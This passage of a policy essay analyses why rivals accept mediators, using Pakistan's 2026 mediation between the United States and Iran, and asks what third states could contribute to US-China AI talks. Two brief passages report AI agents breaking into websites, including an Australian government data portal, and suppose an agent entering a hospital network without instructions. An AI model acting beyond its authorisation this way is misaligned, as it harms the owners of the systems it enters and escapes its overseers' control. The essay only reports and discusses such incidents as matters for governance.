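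Accepting a mediator can also make a government look weak. Greig and Keels (2019) argue in *Reputation and the occurrence and success of mediation in civil wars* that governments facing several possible challengers refuse mediation to show the rest that they will not give in easily.

Rivals may also accept a mediator because of what it can do. Governments that cannot easily talk to each other may need a channel. Or one may want a mediator whose ties to the opponent make it likely that the opponent's offer is genuine and that the opponent will stand by it.

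These reasons may not last. *Forging Consent to UN Mediation Processes* defines consent as willingness to take part with the intention of exploring a settlement. By that definition, a party that attends only to rearm has not consented, and a party that has consented can later withdraw its consent. The study identifies the lack of sustained consent as one of the main obstacles the United Nations faced in Syria.

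### Who offers and who accepts

Most civil wars in the decades after 1945 had no mediator. In *Introducing the Civil Wars Mediation (CWM) dataset*, DeRouen, Bercovitch and Pospieszna used newspaper archives to identify about 460 mediations between 1946 and 2004. They found that these took place in only 92 of the period's 319 civil war episodes, or 29 per cent.

Mediation was more likely in long wars, in wars over territory and in wars where another country had sent forces. It also seemed more likely in deadlier wars, but the evidence for that was weak. Each time a war restarted, mediation became less likely, perhaps because earlier failures discouraged mediators. The model classified about three-quarters of the episodes correctly, only a small improvement on the 71 per cent accuracy of always guessing that there would be no mediator.

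*Will we see helping hands?* found that the visible features of a conflict are much better at predicting whether mediation will take place than whether it will work. This suggests that results depend largely on things outsiders cannot observe.

These records do not separate wars in which nobody offered to mediate from wars in which a party refused. In *Fear of rejection*, Melin, Gartner and Bercovitch (2013) studied both the decision to offer mediation and the decision to accept it in international conflicts. They found that outsiders tend to offer when a conflict is intense, when an agreement looks likely and when they have ties to the conflict, but that belligerents are less willing to accept in those circumstances.

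These opposing effects can hide each other. Suppose outsiders offer to mediate 80 of 100 intense conflicts and the parties accept 25 per cent of the offers, while outsiders offer to mediate 30 of 100 mild conflicts and the parties accept 60 per cent. That makes 20 mediations in the intense conflicts and 18 in the mild ones. A researcher who counted only mediations would conclude that intensity made almost no difference, although it greatly changed how often outsiders offered and how often the parties accepted.

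*When States Mediate* (Melin 2013), a review that cites 1,334 mediation attempts by states since the Second World War, reports that parties become more willing to accept mediation as their losses from a conflict grow. This is hard to reconcile with the finding on intensity, unless fighting can be fierce long before a government becomes unwilling to bear the losses. Melin also notes that a state loses face when a party rejects its offer. Governments therefore have reason to ask privately first, and many refusals would not appear in newspaper archives.

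Would-be mediators also avoid difficult conflicts. Reid, Kadera and Crescenzi (2023), in *Civil War Mediation and the Conflict Environment*, found that outsiders were significantly less likely to offer to mediate a civil war if there were other wars nearby, even when they had historic or security ties to the country. *Democratic Third Parties, Conflict Intensity, and International Mediation* (2021) found that democracies were more likely than other states to mediate civil wars only when fighting killed fewer than about 1,000 people a year. The paper's explanation is that voters punish leaders for failure, so elected leaders choose easier cases.

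If these patterns held for the war of 2026, few democracies or nervous neighbours would have offered to mediate, and the United States and Iran would have hesitated to accept any offer from a state with ties to the conflict.

### From Muscat to Doha

Oman had helped with earlier talks, including those that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. In February 2026 it mediated one round of talks in Oman and another in Geneva. According to Rizzo-Banks in *A New Mediator*, Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, was in Washington on 27 February, hoping to close a deal and reporting unprecedented progress. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed in the war.

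Albusaidi accused the Trump administration of losing control of its foreign policy, and Oman congratulated Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba. Rizzo-Banks thinks the White House's likely anger at the criticism helped push Oman aside. Sonavane (2026), in *SWOT Analysis of Pakistan’s Mediation in West Asia*, adds that Iranian strikes on Omani ports and Qatar had turned the usual go-betweens into targets.

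Pakistan had strong reasons to mediate. It shares a 900-kilometre border with Iran and buys more than 85 per cent of its oil from the Gulf. The war forced its government to order a four-day week for public employees and close schools, according to Chatham House's *What does Pakistan gain from its Iran–US diplomacy?* (2026). Its army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, had also befriended President Trump, whom Pakistan nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize in 2025.

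In March Pakistan carried a 15-point American proposal to Tehran. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Pakistan's Mediation Mirage* reports that the proposal called for Iran to dismantle its nuclear programme and accept limits on its ballistic missiles. Munir spoke to Trump on 22 March. The next day Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, spoke to Iran's president and then suggested holding talks in Islamabad.

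On 7 April, after Trump had threatened that a "whole civilization will die", Sharif announced a ceasefire on social media. On 11 April the American vice president, JD Vance, and the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, led delegations to Islamabad for the highest-level talks between their countries since 1979. After 21 hours they left without an agreement. The truce weakened, and each side blockaded the other in the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

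Pakistan kept its envoys travelling, and on 17 June the two governments concluded the Islamabad Memorandum. They completed it remotely, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Пакистан готов еще раз предоставить площадку для переговоров США и Ирана*. The 14-point text gave them 60 days to agree on lifting sanctions, releasing Iranian assets, reopening the strait and securing Iran's promise not to seek nuclear weapons.

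On 21 June, US and Iranian delegations met at the Swiss resort of Bürgenstock, with Pakistan and now also Qatar mediating. Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pakistan at the Center of US-Iran Peace Talks in Switzerland* (2026) gives Pakistan the lead role and Qatar a supporting one. The meeting produced a joint statement and a roadmap. According to Libnanews' *Iran–US*, the mediators also announced a committee for political follow-up. In early July, the mediators met the two delegations separately in Doha, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Qatar announces conclusion of Doha talks with Iranian, US delegations* (2026).

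The deal then broke down over the strait. Iran insisted that ships use its designated route and coordinate with its forces, while the United States escorted ships through and blockaded Iranian ports. By late August Trump had lost interest in reviving the June terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The two sides talked at the UN General Assembly in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Qatari mediated US-Iran talks end with no breakthrough towards deal* reported that Qatari-mediated talks in the autumn ended without a breakthrough, although Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called them "very intense".

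In early December the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes, though less often than before. Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House on 3 December, and the next day Sharif, visiting Tehran, offered to host talks in Islamabad again. On 5 December Qatar's prime minister admitted that mediation sometimes reached a stalemate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile as leaders at Doha Forum* (2026). A day later, Al Bayan's *باكستان وقطر تنقّبان عن اتفاق سريع بين أمريكا وإيران* (2026) reported that Pakistan and Qatar were looking for a quick deal and that Washington did not rule out contact with Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

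### Which reasons fit the war

Ripeness explains the April ceasefire fairly well. Sonavane describes an American administration that wanted a way out of the war and an Iranian one that knew how hard it would be to go on fighting. Trump's threat also gave both sides a catastrophe to avoid.

The months since August are harder to explain this way, because the deadlock continued but the talks made no progress. One explanation is that the stalemate no longer hurt enough. In the earlier example, a government with a one-in-ten chance of forcing the other to give in looked for a way out when fighting on meant losses of 3 a month. If less frequent strikes reduced those losses to 1, the same chance, worth 2, would be a good reason to keep fighting.

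Iran's position may also have hardened, as it did in 1980. Araghchi said in December that sanctions were harmful but "a cost to pay for our sovereignty", and that Iran would bear it for as long as necessary. His statement is weak evidence of this, because a foreign minister would say the same during a negotiation whether or not he believed it.

Iran and the United States already had ways to communicate, so the lack of a channel only partly explains why they accepted a mediator. Switzerland has represented American interests in Tehran since 1980, Pakistan's embassy in Washington has housed an Iranian office since 1992, and Oman's channel was still working the day before the war. But talking had not kept Iran safe. In June 2025, Israel attacked two days before Oman was due to host another round of talks, and the United States then joined in. After two such experiences, Iran needed a mediator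 who could vouch for Washington more than it needed another way to send messages.

Political cover probably helped, though the evidence is circumstantial. Sharif's announcement meant that neither government had to be the first to declare a ceasefire, and a remote signing meant that Iran's leaders did not have to attend a ceremony with the government that had killed Khamenei. Beardsley's finding suggests that cover should have mattered less in a war this costly. Trump and Vance also both praised Munir in public, so the United States did not treat the mediation as a secret or an embarrassment.

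The war fits the statistical patterns only in part. None of the three mediators had much to fear from voters, since hereditary rulers govern Oman and Qatar, and the army controls Pakistan's foreign policy. But Pakistan borders Iran, was nervous about violence in its region, and had declared "open war" on Afghanistan in February. Going by the average pattern that Reid and her colleagues found, it should have stayed away. Its dependence on Gulf oil may have made staying away look riskier than mediating.

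### Three readings of Pakistan's role

Some observers think Pakistan succeeded because it was not neutral. Belbagi, in *The significance of Pakistan's US-Iran mediation*, argues that Tehran accepted it because the proposals it carried had American backing. Iran needed to know whether an offer really came from Trump, and Munir could find out. Kydd describes a different advantage, in which a party believes a warning because it comes from its own friend. Iran did not need Pakistan to warn it that the United States would fight, because it was already under attack.

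If this reading is right, a mediator's access to Washington should matter more than its independence, and one that falls out of favour there should lose its role, which fits Oman's experience. But access did not let Pakistan hold Washington to the deal. Trump lost interest in the June terms about ten weeks after the two sides agreed to them. Pakistan's closeness to Washington did not wholly reassure Iran either, since Qalibaf implied that a mediator should not always lean to one side.

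Pakistan was also less partial to the United States than this reading suggests. It condemned the American and Israeli attack, hosts no American bases and has no relations with Israel. China, a major buyer of Iranian energy, backed Pakistan's effort in a joint five-point statement in March. In DW's *US-Iran deal* (2026), the analyst Michael Kugelman argues that this backing showed Iran that Beijing supported the process. With China's endorsement, the arrangement began to resemble the mediation teams that did well in Menninga's study of civil wars, which included a friend of each side.

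On a less flattering reading, Pakistan was a messenger for Washington. If so, the terms would likely have stayed American, and the two sides would likely have stopped needing Pakistan once they met. The strongest support for this reading is reports in April that the White House had approved Sharif's ceasefire announcement before he posted it.

The June memorandum counts against this reading. The 15 points demanded that Iran dismantle its nuclear programme, while the memorandum promised talks on ending sanctions and releasing Iran's money in return for a commitment not to seek nuclear weapons. In December Iran wanted to return to that text and Trump did not, which would be odd if Washington had dictated it. Pakistan also kept its role after Vance met the Iranians. A diplomatic source in Islamabad told DW that Pakistani officials had identified compromises and coordinated drafts. That source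 had an interest in saying so, and Sonavane maintains that Pakistan did not negotiate the substance for either side. Iran's hold on the strait may have improved the terms more than any Pakistani draft did.

Sonavane argues that Pakistan was largely the mediator left after the war had eliminated the others. Oman and Qatar had come under fire, Oman had little influence in Washington, and Turkey had poor relations with Iran. If elimination were the only reason, any state that both sides could tolerate could have mediated, and Pakistan should have given way once a more experienced mediator was available again.

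Elimination explains why Oman and Qatar were missing in March, but not why both belligerents accepted Pakistan. Other candidates existed at the time. Rizzo-Banks reports that Turkey and Egypt played quiet but important parts in securing the ceasefire, and Switzerland, which later hosted the talks, was far from the fighting. Qatar returned by June, even though it still hosted the American base that had made it a target, but Pakistan kept the lead at Bürgenstock. Qatar and Pakistan were both still mediating in December.

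The most likely explanation combines the first and third readings. The war left fewer possible mediators, and Pakistan stood out among them because it had personal access to Trump and was still acceptable to Tehran. One war is not enough evidence to tell how much each advantage mattered, and all three readings explain how Pakistan became the mediator better than they explain why the deal failed.

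### What an intermediary on AI would have to bring

Because the United States and China already talk directly, an intermediary on AI would have to do more than carry messages. Political cover might matter more to them than it did to the United States and Iran. If governments need less cover when a conflict is doing them great harm, they may need more in a peacetime race, where the harm is smaller. Either government might accept a third state's draft on testing AI systems when it could not accept the same draft from its rival, much as China released the American airmen for Hammarskjöld. The intermediary would have to let both governments accept the result without appearing to concede, and take the blame if it went wrong.

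An intermediary between rival AI powers could not count on a hurting stalemate, a deadlock that harms both sides. If another month of rivalry did a government almost no harm, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning would be a reason to continue. South Africa's negotiators were willing to act because they expected a catastrophe, so an intermediary might try to persuade both governments that a serious AI disaster is likely enough to worry about. It would need evidence that neither could dismiss as the other's propaganda, such as joint tests of both countries' models.

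In *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, Zartman and de Soto advise outsiders that, before a dispute is ripe for negotiation, they should make negotiating look more attractive and position themselves as future mediators. After an AI accident, the chance for talks might last only a few weeks, too short for a state to make contacts and write a draft from scratch.

Each government would also want to know that an offer really came from the other's leader. Munir could confirm that with Trump, but few states have similar access to both Trump and Xi Jinping. Pakistan once had such access to the leaders of both countries, and it carried President Nixon's messages to Zhou Enlai before Henry Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing in 1971. It gained little from this, according to Chatham House. It had hoped the United States would help prevent East Pakistan from breaking away, but East Pakistan became Bangladesh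 that December.

Access to a leader is useful only while the leader remains interested. The follow-up committee announced at Bürgenstock did not save the June memorandum, because the two governments had incompatible ideas about who would control the strait. An AI agreement that limited "dangerous" training runs without defining them could break down in the same way. An intermediary could supply definitions, as the Singapore Consensus did for researchers, but it should also press both governments to agree, before signing, on how to settle disputes over those definitions.

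The intermediary would also have to be able to withstand the consequences of mediating. In April the United Arab Emirates demanded early repayment of a $3.5 billion loan to Pakistan, which Sonavane connects to Pakistan's attempt to balance between the two sides. In August Pakistan signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia and Turkey, according to Daily Sabah's *Doha Forum exposes regional fears over US-Iran war, Gaza crisis*. Pakistan had already promised in 2025 to treat an attack on Saudi Arabia as an attack on itself, so an Iranian strike there could make it a party to the war. Singapore's dependence on both AI powers could limit it as a mediator in a similar way.

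## Why great powers bypass intermediaries: the US-China AI talks

Washington and Tehran needed Pakistan partly because they were at war and had no embassies in each other's capitals. The United States and China have embassies and trade heavily with each other, and their presidents met three times between May and November 2026. When the two governments resumed official talks on AI that year, no third government is known to have carried messages, chaired a session or written a draft.

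### The case for dealing directly

In *A New Statecraft?* (1999), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik challenged the view that outsiders can shape negotiations by offering information and ideas. He examined five major European Community negotiations, from the Treaty of Rome in the 1950s to the Maastricht Treaty of 1991. Many scholars believed that European Commission officials had shaped the results by launching proposals and brokering compromises. Moravcsik reasoned that these efforts could matter only if the officials had information or ideas that governments lacked and could not easily get.

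He found that they seldom did. National governments had large staffs, knew a good deal about each other's positions and produced plenty of proposals themselves, so the Commission's efforts usually came late or duplicated theirs. The main exception was the Single European Act of 1986, which prepared the way for the single market. The Commission helped to assemble proposals and business support for it that national governments had failed to organise.

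Moravcsik studied partners who were building a common market. Rivals hide more from each other than partners do, but they also spend more on finding out what the other is hiding. Suppose a government has to judge whether its rival would press on with a dangerous AI system. Its own intelligence services are right 90 per cent of the time and think the rival will press on. An outsider's reports are right 60 per cent of the time, like the mediator's signal in Kydd's example. A contrary report from the outsider would lower the probability only from 90 to about 86 per cent, which would rarely change a decision.

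Governments that negotiate directly can also trade one subject against another, as in the earlier two-part dispute, and can draw those subjects from their whole relationship. For example, Washington might accept a longer tariff truce in return for a rule on reporting AI accidents. A mediator asked to help with AI could not propose this exchange, because tariffs would be outside her mandate. She would need a mandate covering the whole relationship, which neither government is likely to give her.

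Status matters too, because accepting a mediator can suggest that a government cannot manage its own affairs, and great powers usually want to be among the states that settle disputes for others. Just before the Beijing summit of May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, published an essay arguing that only China and the United States could lead the world to an effective framework for AI. The essay appears in Concordia AI's survey of Chinese opinion, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A government that agrees with the essay has little reason to accept Switzerland or Singapore as a mediator with the only state it considers its equal.

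The last reason is that both governments are wary of leaks and precedents. If each government in a negotiation has a 5 per cent chance of leaking, adding a third as mediator raises the overall risk from just under 10 per cent to about 14, and a small state may also be easier for foreign spies to penetrate. China rejects outside involvement in its disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea, and in 2016 it refused to recognise an arbitration ruling in favour of the Philippines. Accepting a mediator on AI would make those refusals harder to explain. Washington may fear that a mediator's draft would lead to international rules for American companies.

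### When the agendas do not match

The two governments may still want to discuss different things. Suppose each ranks five subjects by importance, and the only subject on both lists comes fourth on each. Each delegation opens with its own first choice, which the other takes as an attack, and the meeting ends before they reach the shared subject. A convener who had seen both lists would start with that subject. The governments could also find it by exchanging lists, but a government on bad terms with its rival may not want to reveal what it is ready to discuss.

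American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI, as Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in California six months earlier. The American delegation, from the National Security Council and the State Department, raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs, objected to American restrictions on technology and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic".

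In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI credits the Geneva meeting in May with producing this agreement, which may be generous because six months of other diplomacy came in between. The agreement does show that the two lists had something in common, though neither government seems to have made it the focus of the Geneva meeting.

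Better preparation might have saved that meeting, but other obstacles to a second one would have remained. The Biden administration tightened its controls on chip exports in December 2024 and again in its last days, and the Trump administration then gave priority to tariffs. Official talks on AI risks stopped for two years.

### The talks from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Place | Who met | Result on AI |
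|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials of both governments | No joint statement, no date for another round |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start an official AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | New York | Bessent and He Lifeng | First session of the dialogue, during trade talks |
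| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | Next round due in November; a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Spoken understanding on human involvement in military decisions |
| 27 November 2026 | Not announced | Officials (planned) | No result announced by early December |

In Beijing the two governments agreed to talk before they agreed on a subject. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the agenda. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors". China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of safety more broadly, saying the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen.

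Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, began their September talks at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The talks were the eighth round of US-China trade consultations and covered AI, tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier truce, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent and He Lifeng led the AI session themselves, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

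Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts valued the working groups it set up, which might keep later disputes from escalating.

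The trade officials seem to have kept charge of the subject. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry, which had led China's delegation in Geneva, when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent authorities", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public account of what Washington wanted. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would share methods for testing AI systems and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Six days later the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

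Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In its account, Beijing asked for closer coordination on AI safety and for humans to stay in control of the technology, but did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The same article reports that the two governments agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other of incidents. That is weaker than their September announcement that they had agreed to establish a channel.

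The most concrete result of Shenzhen is recorded only in Bessent's remarks. He told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. His descriptions of the agreement also varied. In Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he says that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. An air-defence battery that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. A note confirmed by both sides would have helped here, as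 it would have when Carter and Begin fell out over a promise that neither had written down.

In Shenzhen, Trump also told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he said it had "some bad elements" that needed watching. According to Mint, Fox News reported that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. The two remarks are compatible if Trump wants each country to regulate its own companies, perhaps after consulting the other. The remarks leave little room for a body in which other states vote.

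Whether the November round took place is unclear. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed the date of 27 November and that their teams were settling the agenda and the list of participants, partly online. By early December neither government appears to have announced that the meeting happened or what it produced, so it could have been postponed or held without an announcement.

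### Lending a room

The trade talks that came to include the AI dialogue began in third countries. American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May 2025, London in June, Stockholm in July, Madrid in September and Kuala Lumpur in October. In Geneva they met at a Swiss ambassador's villa, and after two days Washington agreed to cut its new tariffs on China from 145 to 30 per cent and Beijing agreed to cut its tariffs on the United States from 125 to 10 per cent, both for 90 days. None of the five hosts is known to have proposed terms or chaired a session.

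A neutral venue solves a small but real problem when neither rival will travel to the other's country. Suppose each government gains 2 from a meeting but, while relations are bad, loses 3 in standing by travelling there. Neither will go, so they need a third country. Once relations improve and the loss falls to 1, either will go and they no longer need one. The American and Chinese talks followed this pattern, moving from the Swiss villa at the height of the tariff war to a New York bank sixteen months later. Their new Board of Trade needed no venue for its first meeting, which it held by video on 13 November 2026.

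One way to tell a venue from a mediator is to ask how easily another host could have taken its place. Moving the Stockholm round of the trade talks to Madrid would have changed only the logistics. Replacing Algeria in January 1981 would have meant finding another government that both Iran and the United States trusted to certify that the hostages had left. By this test, the hosts of the trade talks were venues, and so was Switzerland at the 2024 AI meeting.

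Hosting talks gives a government access to the parties, but it may not bring much else. The Swiss president, Karin Keller-Sutter, used the Geneva trade talks to discuss Switzerland's own tariffs with Bessent. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, among the highest in the world, and the Swiss spent months negotiating it down. Switzerland had hosted the most successful round of the year and still could not protect its own exports, so a government that hosts AI talks should not expect much say in them.

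### How well the reasons fit

The information argument only partly fits the US-China AI talks. In July, former American officials argued that renewed talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities in AI (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This supports Moravcsik's view that a great power would rather collect information itself than get it from an intermediary. But it also implies that American agencies do not already have this information. Satellites can find a data centre, but they cannot show what a Chinese laboratory does when its model misbehaves in testing. Moravcsik's objection is therefore strong against an outsider who only carries messages, but weaker against one who can examine AI systems.

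Bessent leads for Washington on both relations with China and the AI dialogue, and according to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council also directed and wrote the new chip rule. No outside mediator could link these subjects so easily. But there is no public sign that either government has offered a concession on tariffs or chips in exchange for one on AI. In Shenzhen they instead set the chip dispute aside while discussing AI safety. Including AI in the trade talks also means that a breakdown in those talks could disrupt the AI dialogue, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

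Status explains the style of the talks better than it explains the absence of a mediator. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. After the two presidents and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting there, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said great powers have more resources and a duty to set an example, according to United Daily News' *王毅：美中俄元首會晤是一場和平高峰會* (2026). Xi could not have staged these scenes at talks hosted by a mediator. Yet the United States accepted Pakistan and Qatar as mediators in its war with Iran that same year. Concern for status makes great powers reluctant to use a mediator, but a damaging enough war seems to outweigh it.

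The evidence on leaks and precedents is thinnest, since governments rarely explain what they fear. Keeping others out has not kept the talks secret. Beijing made public a planned military memorandum on preventing accidents, and the South China Morning Post later reported that disagreement among American officials had slowed progress on it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump's speech in Shenzhen fits the fear of precedents, but China's behaviour does not, at least on AI, because Chinese officials keep asking for a larger UN role. If a precedent worries Beijing, it is more likely to concern Taiwan.

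A simpler explanation for much of the record may be that the two presidents were on good terms and could telephone each other, so nobody had to look for a go-between. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." By the same reasoning, problems might arise once one of them is no longer in charge. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits are valuable when they build institutions that don't need a president to settle every dispute.

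### Agreeing on what an incident is

The September agreement left the word "incident" undefined. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments published by The Straits Times whether the word covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, while the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. A duty to report "SI incidents" could therefore cover almost nothing or any chatbot malfunction, depending on which meaning the reader uses.

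Governments could define an incident by its cause, its target or its damage, but each definition leaves something out. If an AI agent broke into a foreign hospital's network without instructions, read some files and left, that would count as an incident under a definition covering AI systems that act outside their orders, or one covering attacks on essential services, but not under one requiring a million dollars of damage. A low threshold has a drawback too. If a channel carried 1,000 notices a year and two of them mattered, the officials receiving them would soon stop reading carefully.

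Technical bodies in third countries have the patience for this work, and both powers concede little by letting them do it. Singapore's table of definitions for researchers is a modest model. A third country may also be the victim, as when OpenAI's agents broke into websites in 2026, including an Australian government data portal. A channel that connects only Washington and Beijing would not help Australia, which would know things about such a case that neither power did.

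### Tests that both sides trust

Bessent says he expects the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, made a similar proposal in May for technical exchanges and joint or parallel exercises on AI-related risks. The two sides can exchange methods without an intermediary, but difficulties start when they get different results and each suspects the other's test.

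Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whom Concordia AI also quotes, warns that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States alone defines. Americans would presumably say the same about a Chinese framework. A laboratory in a third country could help without access to either country's secrets. It could test whether an openly available model helps with cyberattacks, for example, and ask American and Chinese teams to run the same test on the same model. If all three scores were close, each government would have reason to trust the other's figures on models it could not examine. If the American and Chinese scores differed, the third score would help show why.

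Few bodies can do this. The network of government AI safety institutes that the United States launched in November 2024 included Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China. Singapore's mappings to both the American and Chinese frameworks give it an unusual advantage, which it would lose if either government came to see Singapore's laboratory as an arm of the other.

A trusted tester could also help when an incident looks like an attack. Christopher LaRoche asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that an AI agent inside the other's infrastructure was not a deliberate operation. The accused government would deny ordering the intrusion whether or not it had, so its denial would prove little. Engineers from a country with no part in the incident could examine the agent's logs and report whether somebody had ordered the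 intrusion. They would need prompt access to a private company's records, which may be hard to get, and a careful attacker might have forged them.

### Drafts that are ready in time

Track II groups can write texts before governments want them, and the history of nuclear safety shows why that matters. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-related body, wrote guidelines on which nuclear accidents countries should report to each other, and published them in 1985. Few governments paid much attention. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, government experts used the guidelines as a starting point and drafted a convention on early notification in about four weeks that summer. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in September.

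Something similar could be prepared for AI. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Officials managing a trade war have little time for such substantive questions. The Brookings-Tsinghua group, or the researchers behind the Singapore Consensus, could write a first version without committing anyone. Moravcsik would object that Washington and Beijing can hire their own drafters. They can, but in Geneva in 2024, and perhaps again in the summer of 2026, they had the staff and still did not do the preparation.

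Moravcsik's own exception, in which the Commission organised interests that governments had not, is relevant here. AI companies and their engineers hold much of the knowledge a reporting rule would need, and neither government fully controls them. An outsider that persuaded companies in both countries to agree on what to record after an accident would add something new.

### Bringing in other states

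Third states have an interest in what the two powers decide. Sun Chenghao proposes taking the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and then to the United Nations. Cai insists that global AI governance must include developing countries and not become a club of a few technological powers. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's G20 presidency in 2027 for a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, and Switzerland will host the Geneva summit that June.

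The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers gave this idea some support on 25 November, when they backed stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to United Daily News' *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作* (2026). The Netherlands has some standing on the subject because it hosted the first international summit on responsible military AI in 2023, where the United States and China both endorsed a short call to action. But inviting everyone has limits. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 attending countries signed a set of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

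Trump's speech in Shenzhen is the plainest argument against this role. The Chinese think tank's essay comes close to being another, because it treats everyone but the two powers as followers. Kyle Chan of Brookings doubts that even the two powers will go far together, and told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Xiao Qian also thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects where the risks are clearly shared. None of them rejects the technical jobs described above, and none of the people who want other states involved is asking for a mediator between Washington and Beijing.

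The most realistic path may be to start with a bilateral text. If the two governments wrote down what Bessent described on television, Britain or the Netherlands could then offer the same text to other states. Both powers showed in 2024 that they could accept something similar, when China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly and the United States later co-sponsored a Chinese one. Both resolutions were non-binding, which probably made co-sponsoring them easier.

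### If the line goes dead

American and Chinese officials now have many ways to talk. The Korea Times lists a meeting in Washington on crisis communications on 2 and 3 November, and one in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. These channels have a poor record in a crisis. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues, including the one on encounters at sea. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

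China treated talking as a favour that it could withdraw to show displeasure, and it might treat an AI incident channel the same way. Under a new American president or after a quarrel over Taiwan, Beijing might leave a message about a runaway AI agent unanswered because answering would look weak. Replying to Singapore or Switzerland would look less weak. If a message on the direct line had a one-in-five chance of going unanswered, and an intermediary then had an even chance of getting a reply, the fallback would cut the risk of no contact to one in ten.

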